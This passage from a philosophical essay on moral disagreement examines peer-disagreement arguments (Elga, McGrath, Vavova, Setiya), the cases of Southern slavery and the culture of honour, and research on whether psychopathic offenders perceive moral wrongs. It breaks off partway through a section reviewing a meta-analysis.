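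Elga applies the same reasoning to people who have changed their minds. Someone who has had a spiritual revelation, or has suddenly lost her faith, should severely discount what she used to think about the questions affected by the change. The monk and the former nun would both follow this advice by dismissing their earlier outlooks, so it cannot help us decide which of them has gained sight.

### Known scores and home-made scores

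Ann would have a better case if someone had tested both friends against an answer key. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of a certain kind Ann is known to be right 90% of the time and Beth 60%, and that whether one of them errs on a question makes no difference to whether the other does. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- Ann is right and Beth wrong: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36
- Beth is right and Ann wrong: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

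Ann and Beth disagree about 42 of 100 questions, and Ann is right about 36 of those, or roughly 86%. If their errors are connected, the share of disputed questions she gets right can range from 80%, when they are never both wrong about the same question, to 100%, when Ann is wrong only where Beth is wrong too. In each case Ann has good reason to trust her own answer over Beth's, but that reason does not come from the dispute itself.

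Now suppose the friends answer twenty moral questions for which nobody has an answer key, and they differ on twelve. Ann marks both papers by her own answers, giving herself 100% and Beth 40%. Beth marks them by hers and gets the reverse. If Ann put her figures into the calculation above, she would find that she was right in every disagreement, but she had already assumed this when she marked the papers.

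Scores like these can also make a disagreement worse. Elga accepts that if I think a friend has been wrong often enough about related matters, I should become more confident when I learn that she disagrees with me. Suppose Ann is 75% sure that abortion is permissible and takes Beth to be right 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, learning that Beth thinks it wrong should raise Ann's confidence to about 82%:

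(0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If Beth is equally sure of the opposite and has marked the papers in her own way, her confidence should also rise from 75% to 82%. The friends have moved further apart just by learning that they disagree.

The scores also depend on which questions are chosen. Cosker-Rowland objects to Elga that people who disagree about abortion usually agree that it is wrong to enslave people or to torture and kill innocent people for fun. If somebody added a hundred questions as easy as these to the list, the friends would agree on 108 out of 120, and each would give the other a score of 90%. Ann could answer that only questions closely related to abortion should count, just as we would not judge a heart surgeon by how well she removes splinters. But the friends disagree on most of those questions, so narrowing the list would lower Beth's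 score. With several judges instead of two, the pattern of agreement can sometimes give a better estimate of who is accurate.

### McGrath's missing check

In 2008, Sarah McGrath used Sidgwick's rule to argue that our contested moral beliefs are not knowledge. She meant beliefs about questions that both philosophers and the wider public dispute, such as capital punishment and eating meat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her principle is that I do not know something if another person denies it and I have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that I am. McGrath claimed that we are in this position with our contested moral beliefs. Her conclusion is consistent with her defence of moral perception, which was about how we get moral knowledge if we have any.

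The claim needs support, because people can quarrel about something that is well established. The public disputes global warming, for instance, but anyone can find out that the relevant experts largely agree. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reports McGrath's two reasons for thinking that we cannot identify experts on contested moral questions in this way. First, we have no independent check, free of significant controversy, on who is getting the answers right. Second, moral philosophers have studied these questions thoroughly and still disagree. McGrath grants that there may be moral experts, and Ann may even be one. But Ann could not tell that she was one the way a weather forecaster can, by comparing last week's forecasts with last week's weather.

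Sherman points out that even if nobody can identify the experts, there may be other reasons to think one side more likely to be wrong. If two diners disagree about a wine and one has a heavy cold, we can trust that diner less even if neither is an expert. In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argued that McGrath's key premise was inadequately supported and probably false. In her reply, McGrath accepted that an obvious bias, such as a financial interest, can be a reason of this sort. That weakens her general claim, but it helps Ann only if she can show that Beth is biased and that she herself is not.

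Cosker-Rowland describes an objection from Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, who think that McGrath's demand for an independent check would rule out knowledge that people clearly have. Some creationists deny that the earth is millions of years old, regard their pastors as the experts on the question, and say that God planted the fossils to mislead us. These creationists and geologists have no check that both accept, yet it would be absurd to conclude that geologists do not know that the earth is old.

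The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a check must satisfy every opponent. But geologists have a kind of check that Ann and Beth lack. They can try a dating method on rock whose age we know from written records, as they have done with pumice from the eruption that buried Pompeii. A creationist can accept that the method gave the right date, but then has to explain why it should fail for older rock. Ann and Beth can find easy moral questions on which their methods give the same answer, but this is not the same kind of check, because each can rely only on her own moral judgement to decide whether that answer is right.

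### Outliers and majorities

McGrath thinks that being an outlier is itself a reason not to count someone as a peer, whatever his other credentials, so not every dissenter threatens our knowledge. Her argument therefore doesn't extend to beliefs that almost everybody shares. An error theorist who denies that pain is bad may be a brilliant philosopher, but he is so heavily outnumbered that his dissent need not make us doubt that it is.

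Cosker-Rowland's example of a restaurant bill gives this some support. Twenty friends work out how much everyone owes, and nineteen of them get the same answer as I do. The one who got a different answer has probably made a mistake. But this depends on the friends having done the sum separately. If eighteen of the nineteen had copied the other one, their agreement would add no evidence beyond that one person's answer, and most of us did not work out our moral views separately. Outliers can also be right. If Noller had been the only person in the country who could taste PTC, people would have wrongly dismissed him until someone tested him with the eight cups.

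Disagreeing with most of our peers can also require us to adopt their view, not just become less confident in our own. Sherman has some doubts about human cloning but sees nothing inherently wrong with it. In a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans called it wrong. If he counted all Americans as his peers, he would have to become highly confident that cloning is wrong, a view he had never held. The same poll found Americans closely divided on abortion, so if Ann and Beth counted all Americans as their peers, they would both have to suspend judgement.

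Experts may be less evenly divided on the questions McGrath had in mind than she supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Boespflug (2025) for studies indicating that several of these debates have clear majority positions. But philosophers are split on moral theory. Cosker-Rowland quotes a survey in which 35% of tenured moral philosophers favoured duty-based theories, 23% favoured theories based only on consequences, 12% favoured virtue ethics and 30% chose something else. These findings are compatible because philosophers can agree that an act is wrong while disagreeing about why.

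If experts clearly favour one side of a question, McGrath's argument no longer shows that nobody has knowledge about it. But someone on the other side can ask why philosophers count as experts. McGrath herself argued that academics have no better claim to be believed on moral questions than anyone else. Philosophers have read more of the arguments, which should protect them from some mistakes. But they may also have chosen philosophy because they already thought in a certain way, in which case their agreement would partly reflect who becomes a philosopher.

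### When there is too little left to compare

Vavova thinks that conciliationism does not lead to general moral scepticism, because people who disagree deeply have no good reason to count each other as peers. She compares three people with whom you might disagree about abortion. A political ally agrees with you about everything else, a political opponent disagrees with you about a great deal else, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you about every moral question. To assess any of them fairly, you have to set aside whatever is in dispute. You still have plenty of evidence that the ally's moral judgement is good, so his dissent should trouble you. But since you and Clarisse dispute every moral question, you have no evidence left by which to assess her moral judgement, and so no reason to think that she is as likely to be right as you are.

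King has argued, roughly, that you are also left with no reason to think yourself more reliable than Clarisse, and so should give up some of your confidence. Vavova replies that this demands too much. If somebody disagreed with you about everything, including whether snow is white, you could not find any independent reason to trust yourself over her, so on King's view you would have to give up nearly all your beliefs. That would be ordinary scepticism about all knowledge, which has nothing special to do with disagreement. Vavova thinks you need to revise a belief only when you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right.

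This is a good defence of keeping our belief that murder is wrong when Clarisse denies it, but not of calling her blind. Vavova shows why in a different example. She thinks that a leak in her office ceiling comes from ice build-up, and a stranger disagrees. He could be a Californian who has never seen snow, or someone from Wisconsin who knows more about ice than she does. She has no reason to defer to him, but she also can't conclude that she is better placed to judge. If we set aside everything that Clarisse disputes, we are in the same position with her. To call her blind, we would need other evidence, perhaps about how she responds when she sees someone in pain.

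Vavova's argument gives less protection to the beliefs that people actually argue about. Cosker-Rowland observes that someone may share nearly all your moral views, and have your respect as a moral thinker, but disagree with you fundamentally about the status of animals. With so much common ground, her disagreement should count as evidence against your view. Vavova accepts something close to this. She thinks conciliationism may require us to suspend judgement about whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified, and that this would be reasonable because our evidence on these questions may be poor and our biases strong. If Ann and Beth agree on as much else as Cosker-Rowland thinks such opponents usually do, they may both have to be less sure about abortion.

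### The evidence about the act itself

Kieran Setiya rejects conciliationism about ethics. He imagines a stranger who agrees with us about everything else but holds shocking moral views, such as that we should all be utterly selfish. If the stranger were our peer, conciliationism would require us to become agnostic about selfishness. Setiya thinks we should condemn moral monsters rather than defer to them. Vavova and Cosker-Rowland answer that a conciliationist can also condemn the stranger, because we have no reason to regard him as a peer. His sound opinions about geography and medicine do not show that he judges well in ethics.

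Setiya's own explanation, in his book *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), goes further. He thinks the facts about an act are evidence of whether it is wrong, and that this evidence keeps its force when somebody disagrees. If the facts show that an act is cruel, they also show that anyone who denies it has misjudged the act, and we may count that against his reliability. Christensen's Independence principle forbids this inference. Setiya's position resembles what Elga calls the right-reasons view, on which someone who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep their view, while the person who has misjudged it should revise theirs.

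This is partly right. If I watch a man kick a dog for amusement and another bystander shrugs, it would be odd to treat the shrug as I would treat someone else getting a different total on a bill. My best evidence is what I saw the man do to the dog, and Independence requires me to leave it out merely because someone else was unmoved by it.

But Setiya's view helps only a person who has already judged correctly, and both Ann and Beth think they have. If abortion is permissible, Ann may count Beth's verdict as evidence against her, but Beth may not do the same to Ann. If abortion is wrong, the reverse is true. Neither friend can use the view to find out which situation she is in, and someone with no opinion could not use it to decide whom to believe.

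Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, which creates a difficulty for conciliationists. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, considers the version on which two peers should each move halfway towards the other's degree of confidence. Anyone who holds this view knows that some of her peers reject it, so by her own rule she should become less confident of it. This makes it hard to insist, as a settled principle, that Ann must give way to a peer, though it does not show that the friends in the restaurant should stick to their totals.

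### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Some philosophers treat disagreement as a sign that our methods for forming moral beliefs are unreliable, rather than counting Beth's dissent directly against Ann's belief. Suppose a man in a railway station looks up at a clock and correctly concludes that it is ten past three. Unknown to him, half the clocks in the station have stopped, and he happened to look at one that works. He could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Philosophers call such a belief "unsafe", and some think a belief must be safe to be knowledge.

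The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this argument to ethics. Suppose Ann is right about abortion. She reached her view by thinking about cases and noticing how they struck her, and Beth did the same but reached the opposite view. If they used the same method, Ann could perhaps easily have ended up with Beth's view, for instance if she had grown up in Beth's family. Her belief would then be true but unsafe. The argument may also apply to moral beliefs that nobody disputes, if we form them by the same unreliable method.

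No one has yet adequately explained how different Ann's life would have to be before we stopped saying that she could "easily" have disagreed with her present self, or what counts as the same method. Fox and Noller both put the powder on their tongues, but nobody would say that Fox's tasting nothing made Noller's belief that it was bitter unsafe. Noller had a working receptor, so his method was different in the sense that matters.

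Ann could say the same about herself. If she perceives a value that Beth is blind to, they did not use the same method, and Beth's error does not show that Ann could easily have made it too. This would answer the argument, but Ann would need evidence of Beth's blindness besides their disagreement, and Beth could give the same answer about Ann.

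## Slavery and honour in the American South: bias, culture and majorities

Ann needed evidence of Beth's blindness besides their disagreement. Such evidence seems to exist in the dispute over slavery in the American South. Hardly anyone now doubts that slavery was wrong, and it is natural to say that the people who approved of it were blind. But there were a great many of them, and most had seen far more of slavery than we have. Psychologists have also studied a disagreement between Southerners and Northerners about how a man should respond to an insult. It is much harder to say that either side of that disagreement is missing something.

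### A majority that saw nothing wrong

Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, considers a typical case of slavery in the South before the Civil War, which strikes him as wrong. He asks what he should think if it has seemed permissible to most people in history, including most of those who judge such cases as well as he does. If he must give each of their intuitions the same weight as his own, he should think slavery was more likely than not permissible. He finds this conclusion unacceptable and looks for the mistake in the argument.

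Perhaps those people did not judge as well as he does, but this is hard to show. A slave owner might think it would be wrong to enslave his own mother but see nothing wrong in owning the woman who cooks his dinner, and be unable to name a relevant difference between them. Killoren denies that this man is inconsistent. The owner would contradict himself only if he believed that there was no relevant difference between the two women. Similarly, most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop it, and many of them cannot explain the difference.

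Defenders of slavery were not always ignorant of the facts, either. Anyone who lived among enslaved people knew that they married and spoke English, and owners had watched cruelties that we can only dimly imagine. Many white Southerners falsely believed that black people were childlike by nature, but Killoren points out that even someone who believed this would have good reason to oppose slavery, since it is wrong to enslave children.

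Sherman thinks this gives too little attention to the misinformation about race that helped to sustain slavery. He has a point, because a false belief can make people comfortable with an institution that it would not justify even if it were true. But correcting the misinformation would not have changed every slave owner's mind.

McGrath thinks that being heavily outnumbered is a reason to suspect error. If so, there was reason to suspect the early opponents of slavery. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, denounced slave-owning Quakers at their yearly meeting and splashed them with red berry juice. The Quakers disowned him, and he died in 1759. In 1776 the same yearly meeting forbade its members to own slaves. If disagreeing with the majority of one's community were enough to make a person blind, Lay's view would have counted as blindness in 1738 but not in 1776, even though the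 view itself was the same. A response-dependence view has the same problem if it counts most people as the suitable judges, because it implies that slavery was acceptable until majority opinion changed.

### Who was counted

There may never have been a majority in favour of slavery. Killoren notes that the world's population has grown so much since 1800 that people who condemn slavery might outnumber those who have ever accepted it, even if everyone born before then did. He also suggests that slavery may have seemed wrong to many who practised it for profit, or would have if they had let themselves think about it. Sherman adds that slavery in the Americas was unusually brutal, so someone who accepted Roman slavery might have objected to it.

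Sherman also notes that most of the surviving opinions came from the powerful, who were the most likely to benefit from slavery. Enslaved people were often the majority in places that practised it, as they were in South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860. Imagine a county with 400 free people and 600 enslaved people, in which 90% of the free and 10% of the enslaved think slavery permissible. Only 420 of the 1,000 people (360 free and 60 enslaved) approve of it, but a historian who read only the letters and newspapers of the free would report that 90% of the county did.

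An owner could rightly object that the enslaved had at least as strong an interest in condemning slavery as he had in defending it, but unlike him, they also knew what it was like to live under it. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses the pragmatist idea that we can test moral principles by trying out ways of living. On this view, systematic moral biases are more likely to come to light when everyone affected can take part in the trial and in deciding what it showed. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour. Anderson argues that the freed people, by contesting its terms, did much to shape what others understood by freedom.

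Killoren has a different reply to the argument from the majority. He imagines that he is a watchmaker whose watch reads 11:56. A psychologist called Alex has guessed the time, then searched through tens of thousands of watches, all by equally good makers, until he found one that agreed with his guess. It reads 11:50. Killoren thinks he may keep trusting his own watch, because Alex could probably have found a watch to match a wrong guess in such a large batch. He calls such an encounter "rigged". If Alex searched a crowd of ten thousand and found ten people who thought slavery permissible, he would have shown only that at least one person in a thousand thought so.

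The range of opinion in a whole society can also be skewed. In another of Killoren's examples, a disease kills everyone in a tribe who thinks slavery is wrong. Lisa, a visitor from a tribe that condemns slavery, finds that the survivors all approve of it. She should not be impressed, because she would have found the same thing if only one in a hundred had approved before the disease struck. The South also suppressed dissent. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and Southern states punished people for attacking slavery in print. If a traveller had found white Southerners nearly unanimous, part of the reason would have been that dissenters had left or kept quiet.

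Killoren also supposes that a similar disease has killed everyone in Lisa's tribe who approved of slavery. He thinks she may still trust her own intuition, because she did not come across it through any selection. But Rick, who belongs to the other tribe, may trust his for the same reason. Killoren accepts that both could be justified even if they agreed on all the facts about the two diseases. Sherman finds the idea of rigging too unclear to convince him. Even if it is sound, it only gives Lisa and Rick each a reason to discount the opinion of the other's tribe, without showing either of them that the other is blind.

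### What money does to a judgement

The abolitionists had a better reason to distrust their opponents. King pointed out that many people had large financial interests in the slave trade, and that abolitionists could reasonably think these interests had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. McGrath's concession about financial interests, in *Reply to King* (2011), was about this case. Sherman explains that we know money distorts other kinds of judgement, so we can infer that it probably distorts moral ones too. For example, people selling their houses tend to overestimate their value, which we can check against the sale price. The abolitionists could therefore tell that their opponents were likely to be biased, even though they had no similar way to check the moral judgement itself.

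The pattern of opinion fits this explanation. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, remarks that it would be surprising if the South had thought slavery wrong and the North unobjectionable. The explanation is incomplete, though, because most white families in the South owned no slaves. Some hoped to own them, and many valued their standing above black people, but these motives are harder to establish than an owner's profits.

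An enslaved man gained from the belief that he ought to be free, and he was right, so having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false. An interest does change how much we can learn from someone's verdict. Suppose that 95% of slave owners would approve of slavery if it were permissible, and that 90% would still approve if it were wrong. One owner's approval then multiplies the odds that slavery is permissible by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence. An owner's condemnation multiplies the odds that slavery is wrong by 0.10/0.05, or 2. It would take about thirteen owners' approvals, each reached independently, to offset one condemnation.

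The figures are invented, and they assume that owners' verdicts depended at least slightly on the truth. But they explain why Sarah and Angelina Grimké were such damaging witnesses against slavery. The sisters had grown up in a wealthy slave-owning family in Charleston, so nobody could say that they did not know the facts or that they profited from abolition.

Slaveholders may have been biased rather than blind. Thomas Jefferson wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just, yet he owned slaves until he died. He seems to have perceived that slavery was wrong and practised it anyway. Another owner might have grown so used to whippings that he felt nothing when he watched one, as Hildebrand's liar stopped feeling remorse. Both men profited from slavery, so we cannot tell from their profits which of them was blind.

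It would help to know how such people judged slavery when they had nothing to gain from it. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin published a parody in which an Algerian official defends the enslavement of Christians with the arguments a Georgia congressman had just made for American slavery. A reader who was outraged by the Algerian but persuaded by the congressman was able to perceive what was wrong with slavery. Killoren would say, correctly, that this reader was not necessarily inconsistent, since there might be a difference between the two cases that the reader could not put into words. But if he excused slavery only where people like himself gained by it, we would have good reason to suspect his judgement, just as we suspected the married man who excused in himself what he condemned in a neighbour.

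A reader who was indifferent to both kinds of slavery would be a better candidate for blindness. There were probably few such readers, because, as Killoren suspects, the typical owner would have judged his own enslavement wrong. If most owners failed to perceive anything, it was that enslaving the people they owned was just as wrong.

### Claiming an advantage in a present dispute

McGrath's concession covered only the past. She doubted that anyone could point to a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman, writing in 2014, took up the challenge for same-sex marriage and for equality between men and women. He proposed that one side may claim an advantage if it meets three conditions:

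- Most people who have a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
- Even the opponents who lack it would probably have to admit, if they thought about it, that it is one.
- There is a plausible explanation of why they have not noticed that they lack it.

Sherman has heard moving Unitarian sermons in favour of both kinds of equality, but he does not count these as an advantage because his opponents would call them indoctrination. He also does not rest his case on living in a city where he meets many gay people. He thinks this has improved his judgement, but his opponents could say he had given in to peer pressure.

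Dogmatism is a fault that meets Sherman's conditions better. People who refuse to consider that they might be wrong will not correct their mistakes, and most of us readily notice this in our opponents. Resistance to change also meets the conditions better. Nearly everyone believes that some past moral reform was right and that people resisted it for too long, so nearly everyone should be wary of the urge to keep things as they are. Sherman also thinks that people who have studied common errors of reasoning, or who mix with others who have, are more likely to catch their own.

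Many of Sherman's allies have these faults too, but he needs to show only that most of the people without them agree with him. He does not claim that all of them do, and he names the philosopher John Finnis as an opponent of same-sex marriage whom he cannot accuse of dogmatism. McGrath wrote in 2011 that a single opponent can unsettle a belief if we have no more reason to think him mistaken than ourselves. Sherman replies that this seems to contradict her earlier view that we have more reason to think an opponent mistaken if he is greatly outnumbered.

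Sherman's conditions are useful because they identify faults that both sides recognise as faults, though the two sides can still disagree about who has them. Sherman suspects that many opponents of same-sex marriage are dogmatic because they think it wrong to doubt their religion. Those opponents could reply that some supporters refuse to listen to any criticism of it. He admits that he has no hard evidence and calls his explanation a hypothesis that needs testing. He sketches a test for assisted suicide. If people oppose it because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own death, those who have had to confront their death should, other things being equal, oppose it less.

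These are faults in how people handle arguments and evidence, not blindness to a value, and better argument or information might cure them. If Finnis still opposes same-sex marriage after considering the best arguments and information, a supporter could begin to wonder whether he fails to perceive some value in it. But because Finnis has none of the faults Sherman listed, his dissent is also the most serious evidence that Sherman is wrong.

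### The insulted students

Certain kinds of violence among white people are more common in the South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a Southern "culture of honour", which permits a man to respond harshly even to a small insult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace this culture to early settlers in the South, many of whom were descended from herding people, for example in Scotland. Cattle are easy to steal, and a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

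*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) describes three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in either the North or the South. An accomplice of the experimenters bumped into a student and called him an "asshole". The Northerners were relatively unaffected. The Southerners were more likely to think that the insult had damaged their reputation as men. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than the Northerners' did, and so did their testosterone, which the researchers took as a sign of readiness for aggression. They were also more likely to behave aggressively afterwards. Southerners who had not been insulted could be more polite than Northerners, so the Southerners were not ruder in general.

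Cohen and Nisbett also wrote to employers around the country in the name of a job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man who had challenged him to a fight after claiming to have slept with his fiancée. In others he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than Northern employers did to the killer but not to the thief, so they were not simply more forgiving of crime.

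The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that this disagreement might well persist if both sides were fully informed and reasoning well. Northerners and Southerners seem to know the same things about insults, and neither group is obviously biased or reasoning badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Doris and his co-authors acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative. Simon Fitzpatrick replied that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence does not show that the disagreement would survive careful reflection, by which he means comparing judgements about many cases with general principles and revising both until they fit together.

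Fitzpatrick seems right about the students. We can learn from a man's hormones shortly after an insult that he is upset, but he may be furious and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. The employers had time to think before they wrote, although one can sympathise with a killer without approving of what he did. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser also doubted that the honour studies could settle the question. They preferred a study in which Linda Abarbanell and Hauser directly asked people in a rural Mayan community for their moral judgments. People there did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, although people elsewhere commonly do.

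A Southern student could accuse a Northern one of blindness for being humiliated in public without noticing. The Northerner could answer that the Southerner had imagined the humiliation. In a herding community, the Southerner would have a point. If thieves prey on men who ignore insults, an insult does real harm, and a Northerner who moved there would have to learn to recognise it. The two might then share the principle that a man may protect his livelihood and differ only in their circumstances. But Southern students in Michigan had no cattle thieves to deter. Their response to insults had outlived the conditions that made it useful, and we cannot tell from the experiments whether it was a mere habit or the perception of something worth defending.

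### Ways of life

The herdsmen and the planters seem to illustrate John Mackie's 1977 argument from relativity. Mackie thought that differences between moral codes are easier to explain if the codes reflect ways of life than if they express perceptions, most of them badly distorted, of objective values. He said that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. On this view, herdsmen came to admire revenge because it protected their cattle, and planters came to approve of slavery because they lived by it. If Mackie was right that there are no objective values, neither group was blind to one.

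Enoch points out that the argument, as people usually present it, is about our opinions, not values. Even if our opinions reflect only our ways of life, there could be moral truths that no one's opinions track. He admits that this wouldn't comfort a realist much, since everyone would then be more or less blind to them.

A better reply is to explain the disagreement another way. Some of it comes from disagreement about facts, but Enoch doubts that all of it does, because teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make him a defender of human rights. The philosopher Richard Brandt reported that Hopi children tortured their pet birds. According to Killoren, the Hopi seemed fully aware that the birds felt pain, and Brandt could find no factual belief that explained why the Hopi did not object.

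Enoch explains the remaining disagreement mainly by self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, self-interest explains why so few people agree, since agreeing would mean giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are morally horrendous. Self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where usually nobody's income depends on whether a theorem is true. It could even explain what impressed Mackie, since people do not want to believe that they and those they love have been living wickedly. David Brink, another realist, stresses that many people have not reflected systematically on their moral views.

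Mackie and the realists agree that the planters' way of life shaped their opinions about slavery. They disagree about whether it also blinded the planters to a moral truth, and the link between growing cotton and supporting slavery cannot settle that. Enoch concedes this and claims only that realists can explain the link too. He adds that which explanation seems better will depend partly on whether we already had reasons to be realists.

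Honour is harder for the realist to explain. The students gained nothing obvious from their anger, and if the Southerners were reluctant to think badly of their fathers, the Northerners presumably were too. A realist might reply that there is no definite answer to how a man should respond to an insult. Enoch warns against using this reply too freely. If the question has no definite answer, both the person who insists that honour permits a blow and the person who insists that morality forbids it are mistaken, so the realist has to explain two errors instead of one.

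### Missing responses and mistaken verdicts

We can give good evidence that slavery's defenders judged badly without first assuming that slavery was wrong. They profited from it, they usually objected when people like themselves were the slaves, and they suppressed the opinions of those who suffered under it. Some people who had every reason to approve of slavery also came to condemn it. This is stronger evidence of bias than of blindness.

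The honour experiments come closer than the case of slavery to showing that some people lack a response, because the same insult that upset the Southerners left the Northerners nearly unmoved. But they give us no reason to think either that the Northerners missed something real or that the Southerners were responding to something imaginary.

To go further, we would have to ask the same question about honour that we asked about slavery. Cohen and Nisbett's students were all white men, but a code of honour also affects the women and children who depend on such men. If the widows of men who died in fights over insults condemned the code, while the men who had gained respect from it defended it, we would have some reason to distrust its defenders. If the widows said their husbands had been right to fight, it would be harder to dismiss the code as serving only the men who won.

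## Psychopathy and musical anhedonia: measured absences of response

The insulted students differed in their hormones as well as their opinions, which is some evidence that the Northerners were not just hiding their anger. Such measurements might also show that someone lacks a response to a value, whatever he says about it. Psychologists have taken them from psychopathic offenders, who are reputed to feel nothing about the harm they do, and from people with musical anhedonia, who get no pleasure from music but enjoy other things normally.

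### Cleckley's patient and Hare's checklist

Hildebrand took his examples of total blindness to moral value from fiction, but the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley thought he had met such people in his practice. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), he described a patient who took no interest in tragedy or joy, and to whom good and evil meant nothing. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's comparison: "It is as though he were colorblind, despite his sharp intelligence". The man could repeat the right words and say that he understood them, and Cleckley thought the man had no way of discovering that he didn't, whereas Dalton could discover his colour blindness because a geranium changed colour for him by candlelight.

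Many researchers now identify psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare based on Cleckley's criteria. An assessor gives a person 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, and a total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* explains that some items concern feelings and manner, such as callousness and superficial charm, while others concern conduct, such as irresponsibility and juvenile delinquency.

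The checklist goes some way towards identifying people who are blind to values by something other than their verdicts, because the assessor need not ask anyone whether theft is wrong. But it counts bad conduct together with missing feelings, and people who perceive a value can still act against it. In principle, someone could score zero on five items, including those for callousness and remorse, and still reach 30 on the other fifteen. Sackris quotes Jarkko Jalava and colleagues' warning that people classified this way may have only their moral transgressions in common.

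### Hitting and talking in class

The best-known test of whether psychopaths perceive moral wrongs comes from research on children. Young children usually say it would be all right to talk without raising your hand if the teacher allowed it, but that it would not be all right to hit another pupil even if the teacher allowed that. Children as young as three can make this distinction. Psychologists call a wrong "moral" if it would remain wrong whatever the authorities said, and "conventional" if it depends on their rules.

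In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to offenders. According to Sackris, the psychopathic group was ten white men held in a treatment facility, with an average score of 31.6 on a checklist from which Blair had left out four items. Six of the ten failed to separate the moral wrongs from the conventional ones as other people do. Blair concluded that psychopaths were significantly more likely to fail. His explanation, which he repeated in *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, is that a child who hits somebody normally finds the victim's distress unpleasant, and so learns that hitting is bad. A child who is not troubled by the distress might learn only that hitting is against the rules, like talking in class.

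On this account, one would expect psychopaths to say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair's subjects instead insisted that breaking even the conventional rules would be wrong, whatever anyone said. Blair suggested that they were trying to show that they had reformed, in the hope of an early release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions another possibility, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

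The unexpected direction of the mistake does not refute Blair. Someone who cannot tell red from green might call both colours red or both green, perhaps depending on which answer he thought would please the examiner. But a prisoner who could tell the two kinds of wrong apart might also have called everything wrong to please the examiner.

### Sorting with the numbers given

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test that gave offenders no reason to call everything wrong. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they report asking 109 imprisoned offenders to sort a list of wrongs. According to Levy, they told the men that exactly half of the acts would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. The men's total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list, but intelligence and some parts of the psychopathy checklist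 did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy objects that the researchers had changed the question. Blair asked the men for their own views, whereas the new test asked them, in effect, which acts normal people would consider wrong regardless of the rules. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. Levy also objects that knowing how many items belong in each group makes it easier for an intelligent man to work out the pattern. He points out that men who scored high on the emotional items of the checklist did do worse, and suggests that clever guessing helps people only up to a point, after which they have to rely on their own responses.

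In the test with eight cups, a subject who knows that four of them contain PTC still has to taste them to find out which. But an offender has heard since childhood that hitting is wrong, so he can put it in the right group even if he perceives nothing wrong with it, just as a colour-blind man can say that grass is green.

We could test the colour-blind man by asking about something whose colour he has not learnt, such as a stranger's jumper. In the moral case we would need wrongs that nobody has taught the offender about, such as humiliating a colleague by putting a daily reminder of her worst mistake in the office's shared calendar. If psychopathic offenders were as good as other people at judging hitting and theft but much worse at judging cases like this one, we would have reason to think they were relying on learnt rules.

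### Whether the test measures moral understanding

The moral/conventional task has a deeper fault, because the features that are supposed to distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones do not always occur together. These wrongs are supposed to be independent of authority, especially serious, and wrong because they harm someone. Levy observes that pinching someone hurts but is probably less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. A boxer can permit his opponent to punch him, although the rule against punching people is clearly a moral one.

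Some sincere moral views would also lead a person to give the wrong answers. Some religious believers think that cruelty is wrong because God forbids it, and would say that it would be permissible if he allowed it. Their view makes every moral rule depend on authority, but they need not be blind to cruelty. Someone else might think it wrong to jump a queue even where the authorities permit it, because other people have planned their day around the rule. Levy concludes that the task cannot test for morality as such.

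### Thousands of answers

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. They included two kinds of test but left out the moral/conventional task. Some studies asked people about dilemmas, such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to save five others. The rest asked which reasons mattered in deciding, for instance, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People scored higher on this second kind of test if they cited general principles instead of their own interests.

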